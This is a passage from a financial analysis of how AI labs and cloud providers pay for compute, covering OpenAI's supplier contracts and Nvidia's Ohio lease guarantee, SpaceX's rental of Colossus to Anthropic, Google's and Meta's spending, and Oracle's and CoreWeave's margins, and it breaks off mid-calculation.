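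None of these plans succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relays The Information's reporting. OpenAI found it would have to pay a large premium to borrow on its own, while lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts together and share the risk of cost overruns.

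OpenAI and SoftBank compromised over a one-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI had hoped to make it the first data centre it built itself, while SoftBank wanted to own it. In January 2026 each of them put $500 million into SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops data centres and power plants. SB Energy builds and runs the Texas site, and OpenAI designs it, including how the chips are grouped, connected and cooled. OpenAI rents the building from SB Energy, in which it now holds a stake.

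### Why a loss-making lab pays more to borrow

Lenders charge more when they think a borrower might default. Suppose a safe loan earns *f* a year, the borrower has a probability *p* of defaulting within the year, and the lender would recover a share *v* of the loan after a default. To earn as much on average as from a safe loan, the lender must charge an interest rate *r* of

> *r* = (1 + *f* − *p* × *v*) ÷ (1 − *p*) − 1

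With a safe rate of 4%, a 5% chance of default and a recovery of 40%, the rate is 7.4%. If a stronger company promises to make good the loss, the lender loses money only if both companies fail. With a 0.2% chance of that, the rate drops to 4.1%. On $100 billion of debt, the guarantee saves more than $3 billion a year. (These inputs are made up, and real lenders also charge extra for bearing risk.)

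The same applies to a data-centre developer, because it repays its lenders out of the tenant's rent. If the tenant might stop paying, lenders will either charge the developer a higher interest rate, which it will pass on to the tenant, or refuse the loan. Many insurers and pension funds prefer to hold, or must hold, debt with an investment-grade rating, which means a rating agency considers default unlikely. OpenAI has no such rating. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its quarterly report for the period to July that AI model makers have strong demand for compute but cannot get investment-grade financing or sign long-term infrastructure contracts.

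A guarantee moves the risk to the guarantor, which will want something in return. Oracle earns a profit on the capacity it rents to OpenAI, and Nvidia sells more chips.

### The contracts and the changing totals

OpenAI signed agreements with most of the industry's large suppliers while it was failing to finance its own data centres. The cloud companies and chipmakers announced most of the terms below, but the amount for Oracle comes from press reports.

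| Supplier | Date | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2025 | 4.5 gigawatts, for about $300 billion over roughly five years |
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Cloud capacity worth up to $22.4 billion |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | Letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of systems |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts of GPUs, starting in late 2026 |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | Term sheet for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs |
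| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon | November 2025 and February 2026 | $38 billion over seven years, then another $100 billion over eight |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | $10 billion for 750 megawatts through 2028 |

The agreements with published amounts total about $720 billion, and some of the payments fall after 2030. Some agreements are much less binding than others, because the parties can still abandon a letter of intent or a term sheet. The chip deals also overlap with the cloud deals, because some of the chips will go into capacity that OpenAI rents from a cloud company.

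Some suppliers have offered OpenAI financial incentives to be their customer. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI installs AMD's chips. Nvidia originally planned to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems, but by early 2026 it was moving towards a $30 billion stake that didn't depend on installations, according to Tom's Hardware.

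In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a total that included plans that were not yet contracts. The February figure of $600 billion was a forecast of compute spending through 2030, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half.

The $1.4 trillion averages $175 billion a year over eight years. If the later totals cover 2026 to 2030, the February plan averages $120 billion a year and the July plan $171 billion. On these figures, OpenAI scaled back its plans in early 2026 but by July had raised them almost to the original average. The July plan may even exceed the original plan for those five years, since a growing company would expect to spend most of an eight-year total near the end.

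### The Ohio campus and Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI's largest lease is in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy is building a data centre on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it had signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. The press often calls it a 10-gigawatt campus because SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation for it. The rest of the power will go to cooling and other losses, or be held in reserve.

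SB Energy expects to open the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and finish in 2032. It plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The whole build-out could cost as much as $500 billion, according to The New York Times, as cited by Nelson in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*. An amount that large presumably includes chips.

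OpenAI starts paying only when SB Energy hands over finished capacity, which protects it if construction is late. At the rates 22V Research estimated from recent contracts, 8 gigawatts would then cost about $16 billion a year for buildings and power alone, or about $128 billion a year including chips. The first 800 megawatts would cost about $13 billion a year including chips, more than a third of OpenAI's likely 2026 revenue. OpenAI says it will pay from revenue, cash flow and capital from investors.

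Nvidia has guaranteed part of the lease for the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to a total of $105 billion. Dina (2026) explained in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that the guarantee works roughly like the residual value guarantee behind a car lease. Each lease has a guaranteed minimum value. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or stops paying for another reason, SB Energy can be asked to find another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia pays the difference between the minimum value and what SB Energy recovers.

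For example, if a lease had a guaranteed value of $20 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $14 billion, Nvidia would owe the $6 billion difference. It could also take over the lease, or wait up to a year while covering some of the site's costs. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* quotes the regulatory filing in which Nvidia set out these terms.

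Dina's distinction between guaranteeing the buildings and guaranteeing the rent is useful but shouldn't be taken too far, because missed rent triggers the guarantee. Nvidia describes the guarantee as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments", and it does not cover the chips. At 22V Research's rate, rent and power for 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $170 billion over 20 years, so $105 billion would cover roughly 60%. The guarantee for each of the nine data centres begins when its lease starts, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays.

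Nvidia's obligation also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) calls the guarantee a substitute credit rating, which seems right, and this condition is the clearest evidence for it. SB Energy's lenders can rely on Nvidia, which earned $71.5 billion before tax in a single quarter, until they are willing to rely on OpenAI.

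OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out. State of AI argues that this promise is close to worthless because OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent. That is mostly true in a bankruptcy, where Nvidia would be one creditor among many. But the promise does stop OpenAI from abandoning a lease it could afford and leaving Nvidia to pay.

In exchange for its help, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI chips at the site, with limited exceptions. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, estimates that each generation of chips there would bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion. If having no alternative supplier made OpenAI pay 10% more, it would spend an extra $15 billion to $20 billion per generation. That would cancel about five or six years of the interest saving in the $100 billion example above. The exclusivity also prevents OpenAI from filling much of its largest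 campus with the cheaper chips it is designing with Broadcom. The guarantee is unlikely to be cheap, but it could still be worth having, because the campus might not get built without it.

### The plan to build in Georgia

OpenAI still plans to build. It is designing a 3.2-gigawatt project in Georgia and looking for partners to finance it. This gives OpenAI a larger role than it had in Texas, where SB Energy handled both financing and construction, but OpenAI still has the same problem it had in 2025.

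If the Georgia project cost as much per gigawatt as the highest estimate for Ohio, it would cost about $200 billion, including chips. That is far more than the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March, which was already meant to cover its losses until 2028. The buildings and power equipment alone, about a fifth of the total, would cost $40 billion. OpenAI could perhaps pay for those, but it would then run out of money for research much sooner.

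OpenAI can benefit from designing a site even if someone else owns it. It can choose the layout and cooling to suit its own models and future chips, and a partner that supplies only money should accept a smaller profit than one that also manages development. OpenAI may not get those savings, though. Partners that rely only on its promise to pay will charge for the risk, and if they want a guarantor, the guarantor will want something in return.

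### Does early capacity bring revenue?

OpenAI justifies spending ahead of its income by arguing that more compute produces more revenue. This seems to be supported by Friar's figures, which show revenue and capacity each growing roughly tenfold in two years. Year-end run-rate revenue was about $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in 2025. Like Anthropic, OpenAI also has to order compute long before it can use it.

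The same figures could also be explained by revenue growth driving compute growth. OpenAI needs more compute when it has more customers, so capacity would grow after revenue did, even if the extra capacity attracted no one. Both explanations are probably partly true. New compute lets OpenAI train better models and lift usage limits, but this increases revenue only if people want the models.

More seriously, revenue per gigawatt hardly changed, staying at about $10 billion in each of the three years. Recent contracts for fully equipped capacity cost about $16 billion a year per gigawatt. If both figures stayed the same, each gigawatt OpenAI added would increase its annual loss by about $6 billion, even before staff pay. More capacity can make OpenAI profitable only if each gigawatt earns much more than it used to or costs much less.

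That can happen quickly. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about 0.69 times its compute bill, lower than OpenAI's ratio of roughly 0.75 for that year. Six months later, Anthropic's ratio was above 2. OpenAI has not had a similar improvement so far. Its revenue of $35 billion against compute of $50 billion gives a ratio of 0.7 for 2026.

OpenAI's quarterly results for 2026 suggest that products matter at least as much to revenue growth as capacity does. Revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter, then by almost 50% in the third, after OpenAI released popular new models, cut prices and put more effort into AI agents. If capacity had been the main limit, OpenAI would have had little reason to cut prices, because it couldn't have met the extra demand.

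Critics also worry that suppliers are creating the demand for their own products. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports concern that Nvidia's guarantee could produce artificial demand for its chips. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and SB Energy, backs the lease between them, and will sell OpenAI the chips. Nvidia first considered a guarantee of about $250 billion, but reduced it after its own investors objected.

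Huang rejects the charge of circular financing because, he says, OpenAI will pay the lease. This is a fair answer as long as the money comes from customers. In the third quarter, customers' payments covered less than half of OpenAI's costs, so for now it would have to pay much of any new rent with investors' money, some of which comes from Nvidia. Customers are paying OpenAI at a rate of $50 billion a year, so the demand is real, but suppliers' money lets OpenAI order much more than those customers could pay for.

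The guarantee also relies on someone else wanting the Ohio site if OpenAI fails. State of AI points out that this would be a bad time to find a tenant for a multi-gigawatt campus in rural Ohio, and that nobody has ever tried to re-let one that size. How much Nvidia had to pay would depend largely on why OpenAI failed. If OpenAI had lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, that company would probably need the space, and Nvidia might pay very little. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, Nvidia could have to pay most of the guarantee while its own sales were collapsing.

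### If OpenAI's growth slowed

OpenAI could not meet its planned payments from income if growth slowed. The Oracle contract alone averages about $60 billion a year once fully under way, which is more than OpenAI's run-rate revenue. At that revenue, paying Oracle would leave nothing for staff or for what OpenAI owes Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave.

OpenAI has contracted for much more compute than it now uses, so it can't freeze its spending without its suppliers' consent. If it could freeze spending at the third quarter's level, about $84 billion a year, and revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, it would use $34 billion of cash a year. The $122 billion from March would cover that for three and a half years if none of it had been spent.

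OpenAI could drop or delay a good part of its plan before paying for it, so it is less committed than the largest totals suggest. The Georgia project still needs financing, some of the chip agreements began as statements of intent, and most of the Ohio campus will not be ready until after 2028. The contracts with cloud companies are harder to drop or delay, because those companies are already spending, and in some cases borrowing, to build what OpenAI ordered.

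## SpaceX, Google and Meta: labs whose parent companies own data centres

xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own most of the chips their labs use. If ownership made repeated retraining affordable, these labs should find it easier than Anthropic and OpenAI do. Google and Meta do find it easier, but mainly because they earn so much from advertising.

The table compares each parent company's 2025 cash flow with $15 billion, roughly what OpenAI spent on R&D that year. The cash flow figures come from the companies' audited accounts, and the amounts are rounded and in billions of dollars.

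| Parent | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | $15 billion as a share of cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 9% |
| Meta | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 13% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 6.8 | 20.7 | −14.0 | 221% |

These cash figures are what each company had left after paying its own researchers. Alphabet could therefore have added a second research programme the size of OpenAI's and still had money left after its capital expenditure. SpaceX couldn't have paid for half of such a programme, even if it had cut its capital expenditure to zero.

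### SpaceX's AI division before it had tenants

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI makes the Grok models and had bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in 2025. SpaceX reports Grok, X and the data centres as one division, which it now calls Super Intelligence.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
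| 2024 | $2.6 billion | −$1.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | −$2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | −$1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | $0.3 billion to $1.0 billion (estimate) | $16.4 billion |

The figures up to March come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The second-quarter revenue and loss come from SiliconANGLE (2026), and the second-quarter capital expenditure comes from Fortune (2026). The third-quarter revenue and capital expenditure come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). All the 2026 figures are unaudited.

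In 2025 SpaceX's AI division had $1.0 billion left after its cost of revenue and spent $5.1 billion on R&D, mostly to train Grok. That is 20 cents for each dollar of R&D, compared with $1.43 at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The 20 cents overstates what Grok earns, because much of the division's revenue was advertising on X. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the division's revenue without those adverts at 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue. That is about $1.25 billion, and it still includes X's subscriptions and data licences.

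The division used more cash in 2025 than its operating loss shows. It spent $12.7 billion on capital assets but recorded only $3.6 billion of depreciation and amortisation, so most of the cost of its new chips will be recorded as expenses in later years. Morningstar puts its free cash flow for the year at about −$14 billion.

In 2025, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, covered nearly all of the rocket division's shortfall but none of the AI division's, though The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* calls it the "cash machine" that funds everything else. Starlink's division had about $3.0 billion of profit before depreciation and share-based pay left after its capital expenditure, and the rocket division used about $3.2 billion. Outside investors and lenders covered the $14 billion shortfall in the AI division, which makes Grok, much as they cover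 OpenAI's.

Owning its data centres helped xAI build quickly, though speed has little value for a lab without customers waiting. xAI opened the first part of Colossus, in Memphis, in 122 days by reusing an old factory, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days. SpaceX compares this with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site.

### Why SpaceX rents Colossus to a competitor

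Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs in the two Colossus data centres. The agreement's 90-day exit clause applied after the first three months.

SpaceX said the agreement would let it earn money from part of its capacity and later take the chips back for its own projects. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus II and said it had enough capacity for its own models and for Anthropic.

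Outside commentators disagree about whether the chips were idle. Morningstar describes the deal as making money from idle capacity, and the newsletter theinnovationattorney infers from the deal that SpaceX had been using its data centres well below capacity. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, replies that the capacity was not idle, and that SpaceX had warned investors it needed many more AI chips than it could get.

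SpaceX has not published how heavily it was using the chips, so outsiders can't settle this. Both sides could be partly right, since a lab can be short of the newest chips while having older ones to spare. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic took all of the first Colossus, about 300,000, plus part of the second.

SpaceX expected to earn more by renting out its chips, idle or not, than by using them for Grok. Anthropic's rent was $15 billion a year, almost five times what SpaceX's whole AI division, including X, had earned in 2025. Chips are worth much more to a lab that has more demand than it can serve, as Anthropic did. xAI's weakness was therefore a shortage of paying customers, which owning more data centres would not have fixed.

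SpaceX seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, for $60 billion in shares. Cursor brings SpaceX paying customers, a use for its chips and data on how programmers write code. The price was more than twice the $26.5 billion SpaceX's AI division spent on capital assets from 2023 to March 2026.

### What the rent does for SpaceX's accounts

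At full price, the May agreement is about $5.30 per GPU-hour, more than twice the rent of an H100 in 2024. Some of the chips are newer than the H100, and the price includes storage, networking and CPUs. Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

If Anthropic kept paying, SpaceX would collect $26.5 billion in about 21 months, as much as it had spent on all its AI capital assets up to March. The real payback would take longer because SpaceX also has to pay for electricity, staff and the equipment it leases.

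One unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for about $1.5 billion of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, or 19.5%. In the third quarter, Anthropic apparently paid $5.03 billion, which was two-thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI division.

SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, its first as a public company (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). Starlink's division earned $2.37 billion of that, leaving about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets combined. If the rocket division lost $0.6 billion, as it seems to have done in the second quarter, the AI division made about $1.0 billion. Estimating the AI division's costs by adding their reported $4.6 billion annual rise to their quarterly average in late 2025 instead gives a profit of about $0.3 billion.

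Without the $5.03 billion in rent, the AI division would have lost at least $4 billion in the quarter, before counting any savings on electricity, and SpaceX would have made an operating loss. The rent therefore took the division from loss to profit within two quarters, but it didn't make Grok profitable.

The $5.03 billion didn't pay for the construction either, covering 31% of the AI division's capital expenditure for the quarter. SpaceX expected its share sale in June to bring in about $74 billion, which is less than a year of total capital expenditure at the third quarter's pace of $19.6 billion. Analysts expect the company's annual capital expenditure to reach $197 billion in 2028 and its debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut. The $50.7 billion matches SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of 2025, which include much more than loans, so its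 borrowing may have to grow even faster than those figures suggest.

### Rent that can stop in 90 days

Anthropic and SpaceX later agreed on much more capacity, worth up to $120.5 billion in total. They kept the 90-day exit clause, but neither can give notice before early 2027.

The termination clause gives SpaceX almost no protection against falling prices. SpaceX can give notice and charge someone else more if market rents for chips rise, but Anthropic can leave, or threaten to, if they fall. Anthropic expects to pay $37 billion a year once it has all the capacity. If market rents then dropped by 40%, SpaceX would collect only about $22 billion a year from chips it had already bought. A cloud company with a take-or-pay contract would keep collecting the full amount for years, as long as its customer stayed solvent.

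Google has also agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, roughly $30 billion in all. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google could end the agreement or take fewer chips at a lower fee if SpaceX delivered late, and SpaceX probably had to build the capacity first. The original Anthropic agreement was worth about $45 billion over its full term, but SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, as SiliconANGLE reported. The difference is probably money that customers could avoid paying by cancelling.

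SpaceX is nevertheless preparing more capacity for outside customers, which makes it more like a data-centre landlord that also has a lab. Its largest known tenants, Anthropic and Google, are building or leasing large data centres of their own, and both could need less capacity from SpaceX once those open.

### How Google spreads the cost of Gemini

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the equivalent of roughly five million H100s. Its lab, DeepMind, gets much less than that. Half goes to the cloud business, which runs Gemini for business customers and also serves outside tenants, and DeepMind shares the rest with older uses such as recommending videos. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini and DeepMind's research use slightly under half of the total, and isn't sure that this was more than OpenAI had.

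Google uses Gemini in Search, YouTube, Maps and its office software, so a better model can earn back its training cost even if nobody subscribes to it. If a better model raised Alphabet's revenue by 1% from its 2025 level of about $400 billion, it would bring in about $4 billion more a year. It could also keep Google from losing searches to ChatGPT, which could be worth even more, but the revenue this protects wouldn't show up as growth.

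Google has also designed its own accelerators since 2015. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) points out that a company that makes its own chips keeps profit that would otherwise go to its suppliers. It has to pay chip designers and engineers, but that cost is fixed, so the cost per chip falls with each extra TPU that Google installs or leases out. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google for TPUs and cloud hosting average about $17 billion a year, though some of that money came from Google's investment in Anthropic.

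Renting chips to other labs also reduces Google's risk of ordering too many for Gemini. Those labs were short of chips throughout 2026, so if DeepMind needs fewer than expected, Google Cloud can rent the spare ones to them. But when chips are scarce, DeepMind can end up competing with Google Cloud's customers for them. Google's agreement to rent compute from SpaceX for about $11 billion a year suggests that even the largest owner didn't have all the compute it wanted.

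Google has disclosed little about the cost of serving Gemini. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in February 2026 that the cost per unit had fallen by 78% during 2025. Google did not give the total cost, which would still have risen if usage had grown more than about 4.5-fold.

### Google's spending in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft told investors early in 2026 that they would spend a combined $495 billion on capital assets that year, 61% more than in 2025, according to S&P Global. By October their plans had grown to about $595 billion, including up to $205 billion from Alphabet, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

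That is $40 billion more than Alphabet's cash from operations in 2025. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative by October. Axios reported that Alphabet had announced plans in the spring to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, about 40% of the year's capital expenditure.

Even Google no longer pays for all its construction from income. This is weak evidence about whether it can afford to retrain Gemini, because much of the money is for chips and buildings for cloud customers and for use in later years. If Alphabet cut its capital expenditure to the 2025 level and generated as much cash from operations as it did that year, it would have about $73 billion a year to spare. It might lose cloud sales and fall behind other labs, but it could easily pay for a new model. OpenAI can't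 make a comparable cut, because it would still owe money to the companies that built its capacity.

### Meta has no large cloud business

Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s. Outside estimates from mid-2025, cited by Epoch AI, suggest that about half of Meta's compute went to frontier AI and half to the systems that choose posts and adverts for Facebook and Instagram. Frontier AI's share has probably grown since. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the researchers he was recruiting "industry-leading levels of compute".

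Those recommendation systems are Meta's main alternative use for chips. They run on the same kind of hardware as a chatbot, and better recommendations keep people on the apps for longer and help sell advertising. Meta can therefore use its chips even if its frontier models disappoint. But each additional chip probably improves the recommendations by less than the one before, so Meta can profitably use only a limited number this way. To rent out spare chips, Meta would first have to find customers, which Google already has.

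Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on capital assets in 2026, according to the same Fortune article, about twice as much as in 2025. The Next Web reported that Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative by October. Meta's and Alphabet's spending plans were each roughly 125% of the company's 2025 cash from operations. Meta also sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and rents capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it has taken on payments to others despite owning data centres.

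Meta has no large group of outside tenants in its data centres, so it has to justify most of its spending on them through advertising. This may work, since its advertising business is very profitable, but spending on a frontier model is harder to justify this way than spending on recommendations. Meta doesn't publish how much money its frontier models bring in or what they cost to serve.

### How Meta moved Hyperion off its balance sheet

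In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, to build Hyperion, a data centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The deal lets Meta control the campus without paying for most of it upfront. The buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion, excluding the chips.

Meta contributed the land and the construction it had already started. The Blue Owl funds took 80% of the venture, and Meta kept 20%. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash, of which Meta received about $3 billion. The venture raised much of the remaining money by selling bonds to investors, mainly the bond manager Pimco. Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus once it is finished.

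Under this arrangement, the venture records the buildings and the debt on its balance sheet. Blue Owl's 80% share of the cost is about $21.6 billion, which Meta would otherwise have spent as capital expenditure over several years. Meta pays rent instead, so its free cash flow is higher during construction and somewhat lower later.

Meta's first leases last four years, with options to extend. In its accounts, a company normally counts rent for an optional extension as a liability only if it is reasonably certain to extend. Meta could also leave after four years, whereas Anthropic is signing building leases of up to 20 years.

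Investors would not normally pay for a specialised $27 billion campus with only a four-year lease, so Meta also guaranteed the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a cap. Nvidia would do much the same for OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, but Meta is creditworthy enough to guarantee its own lease.

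Meta has therefore moved the buildings off its balance sheet, but it still bears much of the risk that nobody else will want them, and it still has to buy the chips.

Unlike full ownership, the deal caps Meta's loss. If the campus became worthless, Blue Owl's investors and the bondholders would bear any loss above the cap. They presumably charge for that risk through the rent, so Meta is paying for insurance against the worst outcomes.

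### Who absorbs a bad year

The outcome depends on whether one lab does badly or demand falls for everyone.

| | SpaceX | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from other businesses | Starlink, most of it already needed for rockets | Search, YouTube and cloud | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| If only its own models do badly | Rents more chips to other labs | Moves chips to cloud customers and Search | Moves chips to recommendations and adverts |
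| If demand for AI falls everywhere | Tenants can leave within months | Some cloud customers must keep paying | Advertising pays, but spare chips have few buyers |
| Who bears most of the loss | Shareholders, then lenders | Shareholders | Shareholders, and Hyperion's investors beyond the cap |

If a lab's models do badly while its rivals' do well, it is better off owning its data centres than being tied to take-or-pay contracts. SpaceX's Grok, for example, brought in too little to justify its chips, but the chips kept their value because Anthropic badly needed them. A lab that rents capacity might be able to resell it, but would usually need its supplier's permission.

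A general fall in demand would hurt SpaceX much more than Google or Meta. SpaceX has little spare income from other businesses, its tenants can leave quickly, and lenders may be unwilling to fund more construction. Google's cloud contracts pass some of the risk to customers such as Anthropic, although Google's Anthropic shares would lose value at the same time. Meta has no such contracts, but it doesn't depend on selling AI. If its advertising income stayed steady, it could write off a large number of chips and still make a profit.

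An owner can also scale back more easily. SpaceX told investors it could spend less on data centres and move the money to other divisions if it needed less capacity than expected. Orders for chips and power may still be hard to cancel, and owners lose some of this flexibility as they borrow more.

### The lab costs that the parents don't report

None of the three parents publishes separate accounts for its frontier lab. SpaceX comes closest, but its AI division combines Grok with X's advertising, Cursor and rent from other labs. In the third quarter, $7.0 billion of the division's revenue came from a category that covers AI subscriptions, data licences and cloud services. Its largest customer accounted for $5.03 billion of that, which leaves about $2.0 billion for everything else in the category. Grok's share of that remainder isn't public.

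Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general-purpose AI models together with other central corporate costs, while revenue from Gemini is spread across Search, subscriptions and cloud. Meta includes its frontier research in the results of its social apps. Both companies use the same chips for several purposes, so even their own accountants would have to choose how to divide the cost.

Outsiders can't calculate a serving margin for Gemini or Meta's models, or work out whether either lab's income covers its research. They can only see that the parent companies are able to pay for the labs. Alphabet had more than $70 billion of free cash flow in 2025 after Gemini's costs, which would be possible whether Gemini made a profit or lost several billion dollars.

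## Oracle and CoreWeave: what leasing costs compared with owning

Labs that rent compute don't publish what their providers earn from them, but Oracle and CoreWeave, two of the largest providers, publish accounts. Oracle is an established database and business software company that now also runs data centres for AI labs. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose business is almost entirely renting out accelerators. Their margins show roughly how much extra a lab pays to rent chips instead of owning them, and their debts show how likely a lab is to have trouble with its provider.

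Auditors have not checked any of the figures below.

| | Oracle, quarter to August 2026 | CoreWeave, quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $19.3 billion, including $7.4 billion from cloud infrastructure | $3.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 42% | At least 10% |
| Interest | $1.43 billion, or 7% of revenue | $0.85 billion, or 23% of revenue |
| Net result | $4.8 billion profit | $0.7 billion loss |
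| Borrowing | $125.3 billion | $31 billion to $42 billion (estimate) |
| Planned capital expenditure | $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027 | $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 |
| Contracted future revenue | $664 billion | $132.5 billion |
| OpenAI's share of that | Up to 45% | Up to 17% |

In September, Oracle (2026) released most of the figures in its column. Most of CoreWeave's come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said only that its operating margin had reached double digits, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (2026).

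The estimate of CoreWeave's debt is its interest bill divided by an assumed interest rate of 8% to 11% a year. CoreWeave paid 9% to 9.25% on the unsecured bonds it sold in 2025. Its actual debt could be higher, because companies can add some of the interest they pay during construction to the cost of the asset instead of counting it as an expense.

Going by the figures in TipRanks' *Oracle stock is winning the AI narrative*, OpenAI's $300 billion contract made up as much as 60% of Oracle's contracted revenue in October 2025. Oracle has become less dependent on OpenAI but still relies on it heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for at most 22% of CoreWeave's contracted revenue. Microsoft has historically been CoreWeave's largest customer and provided 62% of its revenue in 2024.

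### The 14% margin and what came after

In October 2025, The Information reported that Oracle's gross margin on renting out Nvidia chips had been only about 14% in the three months to August, which worried investors. Fortune's *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand* (2025) reports that Oracle responded the same month with the example of an AI project that would bring in $60 billion over six years at a gross margin of 35%. That would leave $21 billion for interest, overheads and profit.

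Oracle blamed the low margin on the cost of many data centres that had not yet opened. It expected margins of 30% to 40% once most of them were open, Computer Weekly reported.

Oracle's *From the Q3 earnings call* (2026) gives a newer figure of 32%, but only for the AI capacity that Oracle delivered in the quarter to February 2026. The 14% covered all its Nvidia rentals, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Oracle hasn't updated the 32% since, but in September it told investors that its earlier guidance still held even though components had become more expensive.

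A margin of around 30% on chip rental looks believable, based on a rough check of Oracle's accounts. Between the quarter to August 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, Oracle's revenue from cloud and software rose by $4.25 billion, and the cost of delivering them rose by $2.79 billion, so it kept about 34 cents of each extra dollar. Some of the growth came from databases, which are much more profitable than chip rental, but the costs also include new sites that had barely begun to bring in revenue.

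### Interest and CoreWeave's losses

Gross margin leaves out interest, which is one of a landlord's largest costs. Oracle pays an average of about 4.5% a year on its debt, and its operating profit in the latest quarter was 4.7 times its interest expense.

CoreWeave's operating profit doesn't cover its interest. In the second quarter, it had $128 million of adjusted operating income, or 5% of revenue, and $640 million of net interest expense. Interest had been $267 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026). The margin rose to at least 10% in the third quarter, but CoreWeave would have needed 23% to pay the interest.

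Demand for CoreWeave's services is strong, with revenue growing by more than $1 billion in a single quarter. But the company has to borrow to buy chips before they earn anything, and it plans to spend almost three times its 2026 revenue on capital assets. Its margin could rise a good deal further as those chips come into use, but its interest bill will keep growing as long as it builds at this rate.

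### The cost of an hour on one chip

Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and networking, and its owner uses it 90% of the time for five years, after which it is worthless. Spread evenly, the price comes to $1.01 for each hour of use. But whoever put up the $40,000 also needs a return on it. The yearly payment on a loan that covers the whole price takes this into account:

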